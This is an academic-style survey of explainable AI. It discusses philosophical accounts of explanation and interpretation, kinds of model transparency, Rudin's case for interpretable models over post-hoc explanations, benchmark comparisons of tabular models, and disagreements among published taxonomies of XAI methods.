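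Erasmus and colleagues' main claim is that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing explained less explainable. They test this on four theories of explanation. In the oldest, an explanation is a valid deduction that uses at least one law of nature. For instance, a steel ball moves because magnets attract ferrous metals and somebody has brought a magnet close. Replacing that law with a long list of more detailed laws that together imply it would make the deduction harder to follow, but it would still be valid. They argue that the same holds for the other three theories, in which explanations cite statistical laws, causal processes, or the parts and activities of a mechanism.

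Erasmus and colleagues apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in tests it agreed with experts 77% of the time on which of four density categories an image belonged to. To explain one classification, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. They count this as an explanation even though hardly anyone could understand it.

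Such a list doesn't provide understanding, which depends on the person as well as on the explanation. On this view, people need an explanation to understand something, but they can have one without understanding it. Interpretation is then the process of turning an explanation into a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. Someone who only enters positive numbers can replace this rule with a simpler one, that the output equals the input. The new explanation covers fewer cases but is exactly right for those it covers.

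Most interpretations also lose some accuracy, as LIME's local approximations do. Researchers can train a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to imitate a whole network. But a tree that accurately imitates a useful network tends to be very large, so it may be no easier to understand than the network.

Erasmus and colleagues thus distinguish "explanation" from "interpretation", which the field mostly treats as synonyms. In their terms, the lender's network is already explainable, and what people call explainable AI is largely interpretation.

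### Whether complexity makes a network inexplicable

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that Erasmus and colleagues' thesis is either trivial or false. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" just means the causes or states that produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has those, and false if it means that people can always give a true description of them.

One of his reasons is that nobody can verify a network's weights, since many different sets of weights would predict equally well. This seems mistaken. The existence of these other sets shows that the training data don't determine which weights a network will have, but the lender can still read its own network's weights from a file. The applicant can't, so the argument has some force for outsiders.

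Páez has a better objection to treating the weights as laws. The philosopher Hempel, who helped devise the deductive theory, insisted that laws must be general, whereas a list of weights describes one particular artefact. But this objection would also rule out the lender's original formula, which has only four numbers. If the objection succeeds, it shows that a theory about laws of nature fits models badly, regardless of their complexity. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the related complaint that most philosophical accounts borrow theories of scientific explanation and leave aside the mathematical nature of the models.

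In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya challenges the thesis with a fifth theory, that explanations work by unifying different phenomena. Newton's laws are explanatory on this theory because just a few of them account for planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network, by contrast, uses a huge number of weights for one narrow task, so on this theory complexity does make a network less explainable.

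Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. They also argue that unification is a standard for whole theories, and that AI research achieves some unification because researchers use the same methods to analyse many networks. Both sides agree that it is better to ask in what sense AI systems are explainable than whether they are.

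Complexity alone therefore doesn't make a network inexplicable, as long as an explanation only has to be a correct derivation. If the explanation must also use few premises or be something a person can follow, complexity can make a network impossible to explain. A correct derivation alone won't help the applicant much, because the lender could meet that standard by sending her a file of weights.

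Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explaining and interpreting "rather stipulative". In their view, computer scientists start with a model they want to understand, not with an explanation they need to interpret. Erasmus and colleagues also accept that nobody can judge an interpretation without first deciding what makes an explanation understandable. They have defined "interpretation" clearly, but the purpose is still missing, because it depends on what "understandable" means.

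Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" and judge understanding by what people can do with it, such as predicting a system's outputs, improving it or gaming it. Researchers can test these abilities. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants received advice from a system. Those who saw only counterfactuals were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules got better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice. Páez says that a counterfactual shows how to change an output without showing why it changes.

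### Explaining a decision and justifying it

The theories that Erasmus and colleagues use are about why something happened, but the applicant may be asking what entitles the lender to refuse her, which calls for a justification. Krishnan gives the example of asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing. That account could be entirely true and still give no reason to think the answer is correct.

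The applicant's age partly explains the refusal, but that doesn't show that the lender is justified in counting her age against her. Conversely, two missed payments might be a good reason to refuse a loan even if they had no effect on the output of the lender's network.

Beisbart and Räz say that a legal right to an explanation is arguably about justification, since people affected by a decision want to know the reasons for it. They add that giving those reasons still requires some explanation of how the decision came about, though not a full account of how the model works. A lender, for example, can't honestly justify refusing a loan by citing missed payments unless it knows that they affected the decision.

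### Dividing the concept

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, thinks that people who ask for explanations want several things, and that a single definition would hide this. He sorts explanations by whether they concern the model's mechanism or its social setting, and whether they concern a particular case or a general pattern. Each of the four resulting types has its own standard. The last column of the table applies them to the loan.

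| Type | What it concerns | Standard | Possible answer to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the model led to one output | Does it identify factors that would change the output? | Your missed payments lowered your score most |
| Expectation | How the model behaves in general | Does the pattern hold reliably? | More missed payments never raise a score |
| Explication | Whether a particular person understands | Does that person's understanding improve? | The same facts in plain words, compared with an approved applicant |
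| Role | Whether the model is suitable for its job | Does its use meet society's expectations and rules? | A person reviews every refusal, as the rules require |

Yao bases the types on where someone could intervene. An engineer who wants to change an output needs a diagnosis of what to alter in the trained model. A regulator who objects to the model's role might leave the model alone and require human review. No type can replace the others. In Yao's example of a wrong prescription, confirming that a qualified doctor wrote it shows that the person was allowed to prescribe, but not whether they made an error.

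The types depend on each other, however. A clear letter to the applicant might only seem to improve her understanding if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Yao classes saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, as diagnostic. He recommends calling methods for looking inside models "AI Model Diagnostics" so that people don't give them too much authority. He compares these methods to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators start with the recorder, but the cause of a crash may lie in maintenance or regulations, which it doesn't cover.

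This partly answers the critics. A researcher who has to say which type of explanation a heat map provides can no longer use its popularity as evidence of its accuracy, because popularity has no bearing on diagnosis. But only two of Yao's four types have fairly clear standards. Of the other two, explication depends on understanding, which he doesn't define precisely, and role explanations depend on social expectations that, as he says, people seldom state. He leaves measures for all four types to future work, and describes the scheme as neither complete nor the only one possible.

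The role type also extends "explanation" beyond its usual meaning. Yao includes human review and plans for limiting risk, which Krishnan could easily count as alternatives to explanation. Yao and Krishnan might give a lender the same advice and disagree only about whether to call it explanation.

### What the lender would tell the applicant

A lender that followed Krishnan would ask the applicant what she wanted to achieve. If she suspected age discrimination, it could test the model for that directly and show her the results. If she wanted a loan next year, it could tell her how much more income she would need. That is a counterfactual explanation, so the lender would still be using an explanation method after dropping the word. The approach helps less if she only wants to understand the decision, unless the lender accepts understanding as an end in itself.

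Following Erasmus and colleagues, the lender would start from a complete derivation of her score and look for a version she could follow. She could probably follow both the income figure and the table of contributions, so their definition doesn't help the lender choose between the two.

Yao's scheme gives the lender the most guidance, because it shows that the applicant's "why?" could be a request for a diagnosis, a challenge to the use of the model, or both. But even if she wants a diagnosis, the facts the lender should give her still depend on whether she plans to apply again or to complain.

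## Classifying methods by transparency, scope and model type

Most surveys sort explanation methods by technical properties, whereas Yao's scheme starts from what people want to know. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain taxonomies, or classification schemes, and found only three distinctions that they broadly shared. The first is between models that people can understand directly and explanations of models already trained. The second is between explanations of one output and explanations of a whole model. The third is between methods that work on any model and methods that work only on some. Applying the first distinction requires knowing what it means to understand a model directly.

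### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use the inputs and the model's parameters to work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. A model is decomposable if someone could say in words what each input, weight and calculation means. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training works, for example because they can prove that the training will always reach a unique solution. The lender's four-number formula is simulatable and decomposable, and it would also be algorithmically transparent if the lender had fitted it to past loans by a standard statistical method.

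Simulatability depends on a model's size. Anyone can check a formula with four numbers, but a formula with 5,000 inputs requires 5,000 multiplications, and nobody could keep them all in mind. Decision trees have the same problem, since a tree with up to twenty yes-or-no splits in a row can have more than a million end points. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a very large linear model or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

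*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a widely used survey by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), follows this reasoning and treats a decision tree as losing first simulatability and then decomposability as it grows. But surveys also label whole model types. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), lists decision trees as simulatable and linear regression as decomposable. Such labels reveal little about any particular tree or formula.

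Decomposability can fail even in a small model. Lipton mentions that a linear model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether old age is among the inputs. As an invented example, suppose vaccination lowers everyone's risk by 2 percentage points, older people start with a higher risk, and most of them get vaccinated.

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases among them | Unvaccinated | Flu cases among them |
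|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Younger | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

A linear model that predicts flu from vaccination status alone gives vaccination a weight of +2.8 percentage points, because 8.4% of vaccinated people caught flu, compared with 5.6% of unvaccinated people. Adding age as an input changes the weight to −2. Both models describe the data correctly, so the weight has no meaning on its own. Someone who reads the first model's weight without knowing that age was left out could conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

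Linear models can also lose decomposability when people try to make them more accurate. Lipton points out that they often match neural networks only when their inputs are elaborate combinations of the raw data, which may be hard to put into words. Networks usually take the raw data itself, so their inputs at least remain meaningful.

Algorithmic transparency has the least to do with the people who receive explanations. A refused applicant would gain nothing from a proof that a model's training converges. Lipton cares about it because a system may retrain itself on new data with nobody watching, and such a proof gives some confidence in the result. He wrote in 2016 that deep learning offered no such guarantee.

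Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nest the three kinds of transparency, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This works only because they redefine algorithmic transparency as understanding how the model gets from input to output. The nesting fails under Lipton's definitions. A neural network with six weights is simulatable because a person could step through it, but it isn't algorithmically transparent if its training might have ended with different weights. A short formula whose inputs have names like "variable 17" is simulatable but not decomposable.

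### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. The imitation can't be perfect, because then it could replace the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation may not know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

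A model that closely imitates another model's predictions may still rely on different inputs. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The journalists' model could have reproduced the scores well without showing how COMPAS calculates them.

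She also objects to COMPAS on practical grounds. It needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff get each one wrong 1% of the time, over half the forms will contain a mistake. It also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to factor that in themselves without knowing how the rest of the score works. Rudin's alternative is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

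COMPAS is an awkward case for the distinction between transparent models and black boxes. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation indicates that people could understand it if its owner published it. It is a black box because it is secret, whereas a neural network can be a black box because of its complexity, even when its weights are public. Explanation methods address complexity, so publishing COMPAS would do more to make it understandable than applying those methods to it.

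Rudin's argument about imperfect imitation works best against surrogates. A counterfactual doesn't imitate the model, and it can be exactly true. She objects to counterfactuals because the most useful one depends on the person. One loan applicant might find it easier to pay off debt and another to find a better job, and the lender can't easily learn which. Although this objection is about usefulness rather than faithfulness, it still favours transparency, since applicants who had the lender's formula could work out all their options themselves.

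### Whether transparency costs accuracy

Post-hoc explanation lets developers keep whichever model predicts best. How useful this is depends on how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a transparent model. Speith describes the trade-off between performance and explainability as well known, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept it. Rudin calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary. She notes that a diagram of it in DARPA's announcement of its explainability programme was not based on data.

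Rudin's own evidence includes a 2018 competition in which FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Her team entered a transparent model instead, found no difference in performance, and won a prize. In an earlier project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Engineers who could read the simpler models then spotted errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

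Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this might happen often. The argument concerns noisy problems, in which people with identical records can have different outcomes:

1. Noise makes complex models do worse on new cases, because they fit accidents of the training data.
2. Researchers respond by restricting themselves to simpler models.
3. Among these, a larger share perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.
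4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

Loan defaults are noisy in this sense, because two borrowers with the same history may fare differently. Photographs mostly have little of this noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin agrees that enormous neural networks dominate work on images and language. She also counts more models as simple than Breiman did. Her list includes additive models (which give each input its own curve, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data) and small decision trees that a program has optimised as a whole.

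Her position in 2026 has the same limits. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports a keynote in which she argued that the idea of a trade-off is often wrong for lending, criminal justice and healthcare. In one of her examples, her team found that a model predicting breast cancer from mammograms relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model based on those differences, and it did nearly as well. In an interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when a program outlines organs in a scan. She says nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models.

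Recent comparisons support part of her claim. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested many models on four collections of tabular classification tasks. The figures below are average percentages of correct predictions. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model. CatBoost combines too many decision trees for anyone to follow. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained neural network that makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples without further training.

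| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

Logistic regression does badly throughout. The additive model comes within 2 points of CatBoost on every collection and is very slightly ahead on one. In 2018 Rudin suggested judging accuracy against combinations of trees like CatBoost, and by that standard her claim holds up well. But foundation models have raised the standard, and the additive model trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points.

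Eisenberg and colleagues limited the training data to 1,600 rows per dataset, which may favor the foundation model. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of models for tabular data, found that foundation models were especially strong on small datasets. Eisenberg's averages also mix noisy problems with clean ones, so they can't directly test a claim about noisy problems. A comparison on fixed datasets leaves out the benefit Rudin saw in New York, where people read the model and repaired the data.

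Evidence about linear models alone is more one-sided. Erickson and colleagues rank models by Elo ratings, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) gives Elo ratings for BeyondArena's 98 classification datasets. The best foundation model has 1,405 points and the best linear entry has 949, which implies that the foundation model would win about 93% of the time. But Elo ratings count narrow wins the same as large ones, and the size of the difference varies widely. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another combination of trees, scored 0.716. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, XGBoost 0.974 and a single decision tree 0.932.

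A developer can't tell from average results how much accuracy a transparent model would lose on a particular problem. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds. This takes work because there are many transparent models to try. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Models designed to stay small also took much longer to train. One of Rudin's proposals would shift the burden to sellers of black boxes by requiring them to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. Whether the remaining gap justifies a black box depends on the decision the model is used for. A lender might give up two points of accuracy to check its model for dangerous patterns, while a hospital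 might not.

### A transparent rule chosen by a black box

Some researchers try to avoid the choice by combining the two kinds of model. Eisenberg and colleagues built a system called TICL³, which came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on the four collections. In rough outline, it would handle a loan application by first fitting one linear formula for all applicants to the foundation model's predictions. It would then use the foundation model to find past applicants who resemble the new one, fit a linear correction to them, and make the decision with the corrected formula.

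LIME's formula only describes a decision the network has made, whereas the formula in TICL³ produces the class scores. The contributions of the inputs add up to these scores exactly. But Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the contributions leave out how the inputs affected the choice of similar applicants and the fitted weights. For example, an applicant's age could have a weight of zero in her formula and still have determined whom the system compared her with.

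*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a related approach, predicting by a weighted vote of training examples. Its versions came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model on 55 datasets. A recipient can see which past cases counted and how much, but a network still determines which cases are similar. Eisenberg and colleagues call their system interpretable by design, which is fair for its last step. A regulator looking for age discrimination would also have to examine the earlier steps, and might need a post-hoc method to do so.

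### Local, global and in between

An explanation is local if it concerns a single output, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Taxonomies often apply this distinction only to post-hoc methods, but Speith points out that it also makes sense for transparent models, because someone might be able to trace one decision of a very large decision tree without understanding the whole tree. For example, a tree with twenty levels of questions can have about a million end points, but an applicant would have to check at most twenty answers to trace her own decision. The tree is transparent enough for her, but opaque to a regulator who wants to know how it treats young applicants in general.

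Rudin describes a lending model that takes advantage of this. It refuses a loan if the applicant meets any condition on a list, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. Even if the list contained hundreds of conditions, the lender could fully explain a refusal by showing the applicant one that she met. Fixing that one might not get her the loan, though, because she might meet others. Approvals have no such short explanation, since the model approves a loan only when the applicant meets none of the conditions.

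Speith also mentions a middle level, the cohort, which concerns a group of cases. In the tree, for example, everyone who reaches the same end point has given the same answers. When the lender sends the twenty answers to one applicant, they are a local explanation. An auditor can also read them as a cohort explanation that describes everyone who was refused at that point.

Global explanations often average over people, which can hide differences between them. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output as one input varies. To draw one for income, the lender would set every applicant's income to 30,000, leave their other details alone, run the model and average the scores. It would then repeat this for 40,000 and other values. Suppose the model is the network that subtracts an extra point from applicants who earn under 35,000 and have missed a payment, and the data contain only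 the refused applicant and the reference applicant.

| Income set to | Refused applicant's score | Reference applicant's score | Average on the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | −1.75 | 3 | 0.625 |
| 40,000 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.125 |

The plot rises by 1.5 points. The higher income would gain the refused applicant 2 points and the reference applicant 1 point, so the global explanation is correct on average but wrong for each applicant.

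### Which models a method works on

Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so in principle they work on any model. LIME is the standard example. Model-specific methods rely on the internals of one type of model, and Speith records a "model class-specific" level in between. Saliency maps belong to this middle level because they need a gradient, which is available for neural networks of very different designs and for the lender's formula. A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the map would be blank.

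SHAP is harder to classify. Its definition refers only to a model's outputs, but for linear formulas with independent inputs one can calculate the values more quickly from the weights, and Lundberg and Lee give shortcuts for other types of model. The same SHAP values can therefore come from a model-agnostic or a model-specific calculation. Counterfactuals are similar, since simple algebra was enough for the lender's formula but the network required a search. In both cases the label describes how someone computed the explanation, and the recipient may not be able to tell which kind of calculation they used.

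A model-agnostic method can be used only by people who can run the model on inputs of their choice. Rudin notes that the owner of a proprietary model may not allow outsiders even that much access.

### Six explanations on every axis

The table places six familiar cases on all the axes. A question mark shows a doubtful entry.

| Case | Transparency | Stage | Scope | Model type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
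| Small linear model | All three kinds (?) | Transparent model | Local and global | Does not apply |
| LIME | Simulatable formula, opaque original (?) | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic |
| SHAP | Does not apply | Post-hoc | Local, or global if averaged (?) | Agnostic or specific (?) |
| Saliency map | Does not apply | Post-hoc | Local | Class-specific |
| Counterfactual | Does not apply | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic or specific (?) |
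| Partial dependence plot | Does not apply | Post-hoc | Global, or cohort (?) | Agnostic |

The small linear model is decomposable only if its inputs have clear meanings, and the flu example shows that even then its weights can mislead. Transparency is a property of models, so it doesn't apply to most of the post-hoc methods. LIME is an exception because it produces its own model. A person can follow that model's formula, but this doesn't make the network any more transparent.

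Some entries for scope are doubtful because the scope depends on how people use the results. An analyst who averages the size of SHAP values over thousands of applicants gets a global summary, and one who draws a partial dependence plot for applicants under 25 gets a cohort explanation. All five methods are post-hoc, but that doesn't imply that the model is opaque. All of them except the saliency map would work on a decision tree small enough to read.

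Classifying methods by transparency, scope and model type does not show what each method is for. LIME and counterfactual explanations both count as post-hoc, local and usable on any model, so these labels do not help a developer choose between them. But an applicant who wants a loan next year can act on a counterfactual explanation, while an engineer looking for accidental patterns would probably learn more from LIME.

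## Why the published taxonomies disagree

Surveys mostly agree that LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, but they agree much less on finer details and often classify the same method differently. Speith found that this disagreement has a lot to do with how researchers build taxonomies. He reviewed eleven papers chosen to represent the field, though the review was not systematic. One paper sorts methods mainly by how they work, one sorts them mainly by what they produce, five use several independent dimensions, and four mix these approaches.

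| Basis of the taxonomy | Main categories | Readers it suits, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|
| How a method works | Making small changes to the input; using the model's structure, such as its gradients; combining other explanations; changing the model's design; extracting examples | People developing new methods |
| What it produces | Feature importance; surrogate models; examples | People choosing a method for an application |
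| Independent dimensions | Transparent or post-hoc; model-agnostic or model-specific; local or global; sometimes also output format and type of problem | People who want an overview of the field, including those from other disciplines |
| A mixture | Simplification; feature relevance; visual explanation; local explanation | Newcomers |

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues built one of the mixed taxonomies, which covers about 400 publications. They first separate transparent models from post-hoc methods, then divide the post-hoc methods into those that work on any model and those made for a particular type of model. At the lowest level they use categories such as "visual explanation" and "explanation by simplification", which means building a simpler model that behaves like the original. They add a second taxonomy just for deep learning, with criteria such as whether an explanation concerns a particular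 layer of the network.

### Where LIME belongs

Suppose the lender uses LIME to explain the refusal and shows the weights of LIME's formula as a bar chart. Someone could call LIME a perturbation method because it works by changing inputs, here in copies of the application. Others could call it a surrogate method because of the formula, or a feature-importance method because of the weights. It is also local, and the chart makes it visual.

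The published taxonomies make different choices among these.

| Taxonomy | Basis | Category for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | How it works | Explaining with surrogates |
| McDermid and colleagues | What it produces | Feature importance, by perturbation |
| Vilone and Longo | Independent dimensions | "Mixed" output format |
| Angelov and colleagues | Mixture | Surrogate model |
| Belle and Papantonis | Mixture | Explanation by simplification |
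| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Mixture | Explanation by simplification, and local explanation |

The published taxonomies disagree less than they appear to, because "surrogate" and "simplification" are two names for the same category. A newcomer could think that "simplification" means simplifying the original model, which some other methods do. LIME is still classified differently, as a surrogate in some taxonomies and as feature importance in another. Both classifications are right, since LIME produces a surrogate whose weights measure the importance of each input.

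### Overlapping categories and mixed principles

Authors often draw their categories as if each method belonged in only one, though some acknowledge that a method can belong in several. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for example, write that LIME falls under both simplification and local explanation, but Speith points out that the mixed taxonomies still show these categories side by side in their diagrams.

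The mixed taxonomies also divide methods by different criteria at the same level. "Local" describes an explanation's scope, whereas "visual" describes its presentation, so one method can fit both categories. Speith thinks LIME could plausibly go in all four of the usual mixed categories.

Classifying methods by one principle at a time would not remove every overlap. If the principle is what a method produces, LIME belongs under both surrogates and feature importance, because it produces both.

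Mixing principles has also led to plain mistakes. Belle and Papantonis, like Angelov and colleagues, leave local and visual explanations out of the branch for model-specific methods, even though saliency maps are local, visual and limited to certain types of model.

Taxonomies can also disagree when they use the same principle. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are two feature-attribution methods for neural networks. McDermid and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. Each label describes part of Integrated Gradients, which uses both gradients and altered inputs because it averages gradients along a path between two inputs, as Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) explain in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The disagreement over DeepLIFT may arise because it has several variants.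 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of a single family of methods, warns that some of its own entries depend on which variant one treats as standard.

### Speith's three remedies

Speith first proposes a combined taxonomy. It keeps the independent dimensions and adds how a method works, what it produces and its output format. A method can fall into more than one category on many of these dimensions. Most of the labels that seemed to conflict then describe different aspects of a method. LIME, for example, would be classified as post-hoc, model-agnostic, local and perturbation-based, and as producing both a surrogate and feature importance.

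People could still disagree about the answers. Speith says that counterfactual explanations produce feature relevance, but telling the applicant that an extra 7,500 in income would have secured the loan doesn't show how much her income contributed to the refusal. McDermid and colleagues class counterfactuals as examples, which makes sense because the altered application is an example of one that would have succeeded.

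The combined taxonomy is also large. Even if each method could have only one value per dimension, the taxonomy would allow 336 descriptions of a post-hoc method (two scopes, two levels of applicability, four ways of working, three results and seven output formats). This count excludes the type of problem and the input data.

Speith's second proposal, which builds on Sokol and Flach's fact sheets, is a database where people could search and compare methods by these dimensions. The third is a decision tree that leads people to a method through a series of questions. An early question might be whether the system already exists, and later ones might be about the kind of result someone needs. A method could appear at the end of several branches, because it may serve several purposes. Speith also suggests separate trees for different areas of application, since some methods may be unsuitable when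 lives are at stake. Of his proposals, the decision tree comes closest to addressing the question of purpose, but he only sketches it.

Later researchers have drawn on his review to create further taxonomies. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) cites him for one dimension of a new scheme, which replaces the split between transparent and post-hoc with three levels. At the first level, the model uses the explanation to make its prediction. At the second, the explanation reflects the model's internals but plays no part in the prediction. At the third, the explanation is entirely separate from the model. This refinement is sensible, but it adds another set of categories for readers to learn.

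### Merging more than fifty surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel had already tried to merge taxonomies on a larger scale. They analysed over 70 surveys, described more than 50 of them, matched terms that meant the same thing and arranged the results in the order someone might follow to build an explanation system. The first part covers the problem, including the task and how interpretable the model already is. The second covers the method, including its inputs, its outputs and whether users can interact with it. The third covers how to measure the quality of explanations. They then classified more than 50 methods.

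Merging the taxonomies gives researchers a shared vocabulary. Model-agnostic methods, for example, have also been called "pedagogical" or "black-box" methods, and someone who knows only one of these names could miss relevant work. Merging also produces a longer checklist. Schwalbe and Finzel found that even the most detailed earlier collections each had features that the others lacked. A lender that uses the merged scheme to write its requirements might remember to ask whether an explanation would reveal private information, or how many times a method has to run the model.

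Merging terms can also remove useful distinctions. Some methods build a model that imitates the whole original, and others approximate only one aspect of it, such as the influence of each input. Schwalbe and Finzel found the two hard to tell apart, so they use "surrogate" for both kinds of helper model. They still describe LIME as a "corner case" because it both measures feature importance and approximates the model's decision boundary.

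Schwalbe and Finzel's full scheme is too detailed to take in at a glance, so they compare their example methods on seven criteria. LIME and SHAP have the same entry on every criterion. The comparison would not help a developer choose between them, even though the two methods calculate their numbers very differently.

The merger also leaves out the purpose of an explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel write that designers should first work out what the application requires, but they put that analysis outside the scope of their paper. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list nine goals, such as fairness and trustworthiness, and name the main audience for each. But their tree of methods doesn't use these goals, so a reader who wants a method for checking fairness has to connect the goals to the tree. Sorting by goal wouldn't put each method in a single category either, since they list the original LIME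 paper under four goals: trustworthiness, transferability, informativeness and accessibility.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) tries to unify methods by describing their steps instead of labelling each one. Its framework has five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, carrying out any further analysis, and selecting what to tell the recipient. For LIME, someone first puts the inputs into a human-readable form. The method then records the model's outputs, fits its formula and presents the weights. Nobody has to decide whether LIME is a surrogate or a feature-importance method, because fitting the formula and presenting its weights are separate steps.

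Zhong's framework also exposes problems that labels hide. LIME may calculate its weights correctly for inputs that mean nothing to the recipient, and the label "local, post-hoc" would still be accurate. But the framework takes more work to apply than a label, and the evidence for it is thin. Zhong compared it with two earlier frameworks on three hand-picked methods, did all the coding alone and ran no user study.

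### Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent taxonomies keep the old axes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses stage, type and scope to sort methods for models that analyse tissue images. It describes the three axes as independent, but also reports that most methods in the field are post-hoc, model-specific and local, so the axes do little to help a pathologist choose among those methods. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) adds a division between surrogate and attribution methods, two categories that LIME combines.

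*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) finds no universal taxonomy for language models either. It uses four groups: attention-based methods (which use the weights a model gives to different parts of a text), gradient-based attribution, feature attribution and example-based methods. It acknowledges that such groups overlap, and gradient-based attribution is itself a kind of feature attribution.

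*Towards Transparent AI* (2025) groups explanation methods along a new axis, the architecture of the language model. The three groups are for models with only an encoder, which represents text as numbers, models with only a decoder, which generates text, and models with both. This could help an engineer find methods that suit a model they already have. But LIME is model-agnostic, so it could belong in all three groups.

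Some of the new schemes also mix principles of classification. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) divides research into local explanations, global analyses and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a trained network. The first two categories are defined by scope and the third by what researchers examine, so they can overlap: mechanistic research can examine the computations behind one output or behind the model's general behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic methods. It classes LIME as attributional, although LIME also fits its definition of behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box. One of the four headings in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) is "Applications and Challenges", which is not a kind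 of method.

Language models can also write explanations of their own outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls these self-explanations and warns that they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Self-explanations fit poorly into the division between transparent models and post-hoc methods, because the model produces them without a separate method but is no easier to follow.

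*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) keeps the old axes and adds a more promising one, based on what an explanation is meant to describe. Its four levels include patterns in the population the data came from and the real mechanism behind the outcomes. Separating these two would help with the asthma rule, which was true of the patients in the hospital data but false as a claim about how asthma affects people with pneumonia.

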